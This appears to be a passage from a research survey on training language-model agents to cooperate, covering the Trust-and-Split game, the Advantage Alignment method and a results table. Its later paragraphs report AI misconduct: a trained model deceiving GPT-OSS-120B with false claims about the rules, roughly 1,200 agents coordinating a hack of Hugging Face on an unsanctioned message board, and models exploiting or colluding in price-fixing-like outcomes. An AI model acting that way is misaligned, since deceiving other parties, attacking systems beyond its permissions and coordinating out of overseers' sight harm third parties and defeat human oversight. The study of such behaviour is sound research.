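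If both players always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, which is worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If they describe their hands honestly and leave all the coins to the player who values them more, the average is 50. Because the winning hand varies from round to round, both players gain over time.

The researchers first rewarded each model for its own points. Models from several families started out cooperating to some degree in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but all became greedy with training. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to be honest about their hands and then ask for every coin. Whatever cooperative habits the models had from earlier training did not last once selfish play earned more.

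Rewarding each model for the sum of both players' points produced nearly perfect cooperation, but these models were easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. Let A¹ₜ be how much better agent 1's move at time t turned out for agent 1 than expected, and A²ₜ the same for agent 2. Agent 1 then reinforces its move in proportion to

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …)

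where β sets the weight of the added term. The sum in brackets is positive if things have recently gone well for agent 1. Suppose that a generous move costs agent 1 a point and gives agent 2 three, and take β and γ as 1. If agent 1's recent advantages add up to 2, the move scores −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, so agent 1 becomes more likely to repeat it. If they add up to −2, it scores −7, and agent 1 becomes less likely to. The agent thus learns to help a partner who treats it well and to stop helping one who doesn't.

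The table shows the average points per round in Trust-and-Split for different pairs of trained models, all based on Qwen2.5-7B.

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Summed reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
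| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |

If the goal is the highest total points and the same people train both players, training both on the summed reward is best. Against a greedy player, a player trained on the summed reward still produces a higher total than an Advantage Alignment player does, but the greedy player takes most of the points and has no reason to change. Advantage Alignment protects the player who uses it, and may improve the total later if the other player is still learning. A new model trained for its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment player learned to cooperate.

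They also trained a model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI that had not trained on the game. The smaller model learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B's readiness to cooperate, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers had set to reason only briefly, accepted such claims.

Advantage Alignment was unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down. Training also requires access to both players' rewards, which rival companies might not share. *Large Language Models over Networks* objects more generally that joint training assumes a fixed team, while agents on a network often have different owners and meet partners they have never trained with.

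Training agents together can take less memory if they share one set of weights and each receives a different prompt. *Dr. MAS* (2026) includes this arrangement in its formal description. But *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) warns that shared weights can make agents behave identically when the task requires different roles. It also reports that cooperation depended on the incentives in the task and could not be inferred from the reward curve. A rising reward may therefore mean only that each agent has become better at working alone.

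### Cooperation against the operators' aims

Agents that cooperate well with one another may still work against the people responsible for them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an evaluation exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. Over several days, agents used the board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident did not test human feedback on groups.

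Methods that encourage cooperation can also be used for harmful purposes. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language models to influence how other models learn. In some games, the trained model led the other models to outcomes that benefited both sides, and in other games to outcomes it could exploit. Tewolde and colleagues likewise warn that their mechanisms could support collusion at the expense of people outside the group.

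One of their games, the Traveler's Dilemma, illustrates the danger. They describe it as a contest between two sellers who choose prices from 2 to 5. The cooperative outcome is for both to charge 5, and selection led the models to it under repetition, mediators and contracts. The sellers' combined payoff rises from 4 to 10, but if the extra 6 comes from their customers, it is only a transfer. A judge who saw only the sellers' payoffs would approve of this outcome, though a competition authority might call it price-fixing.
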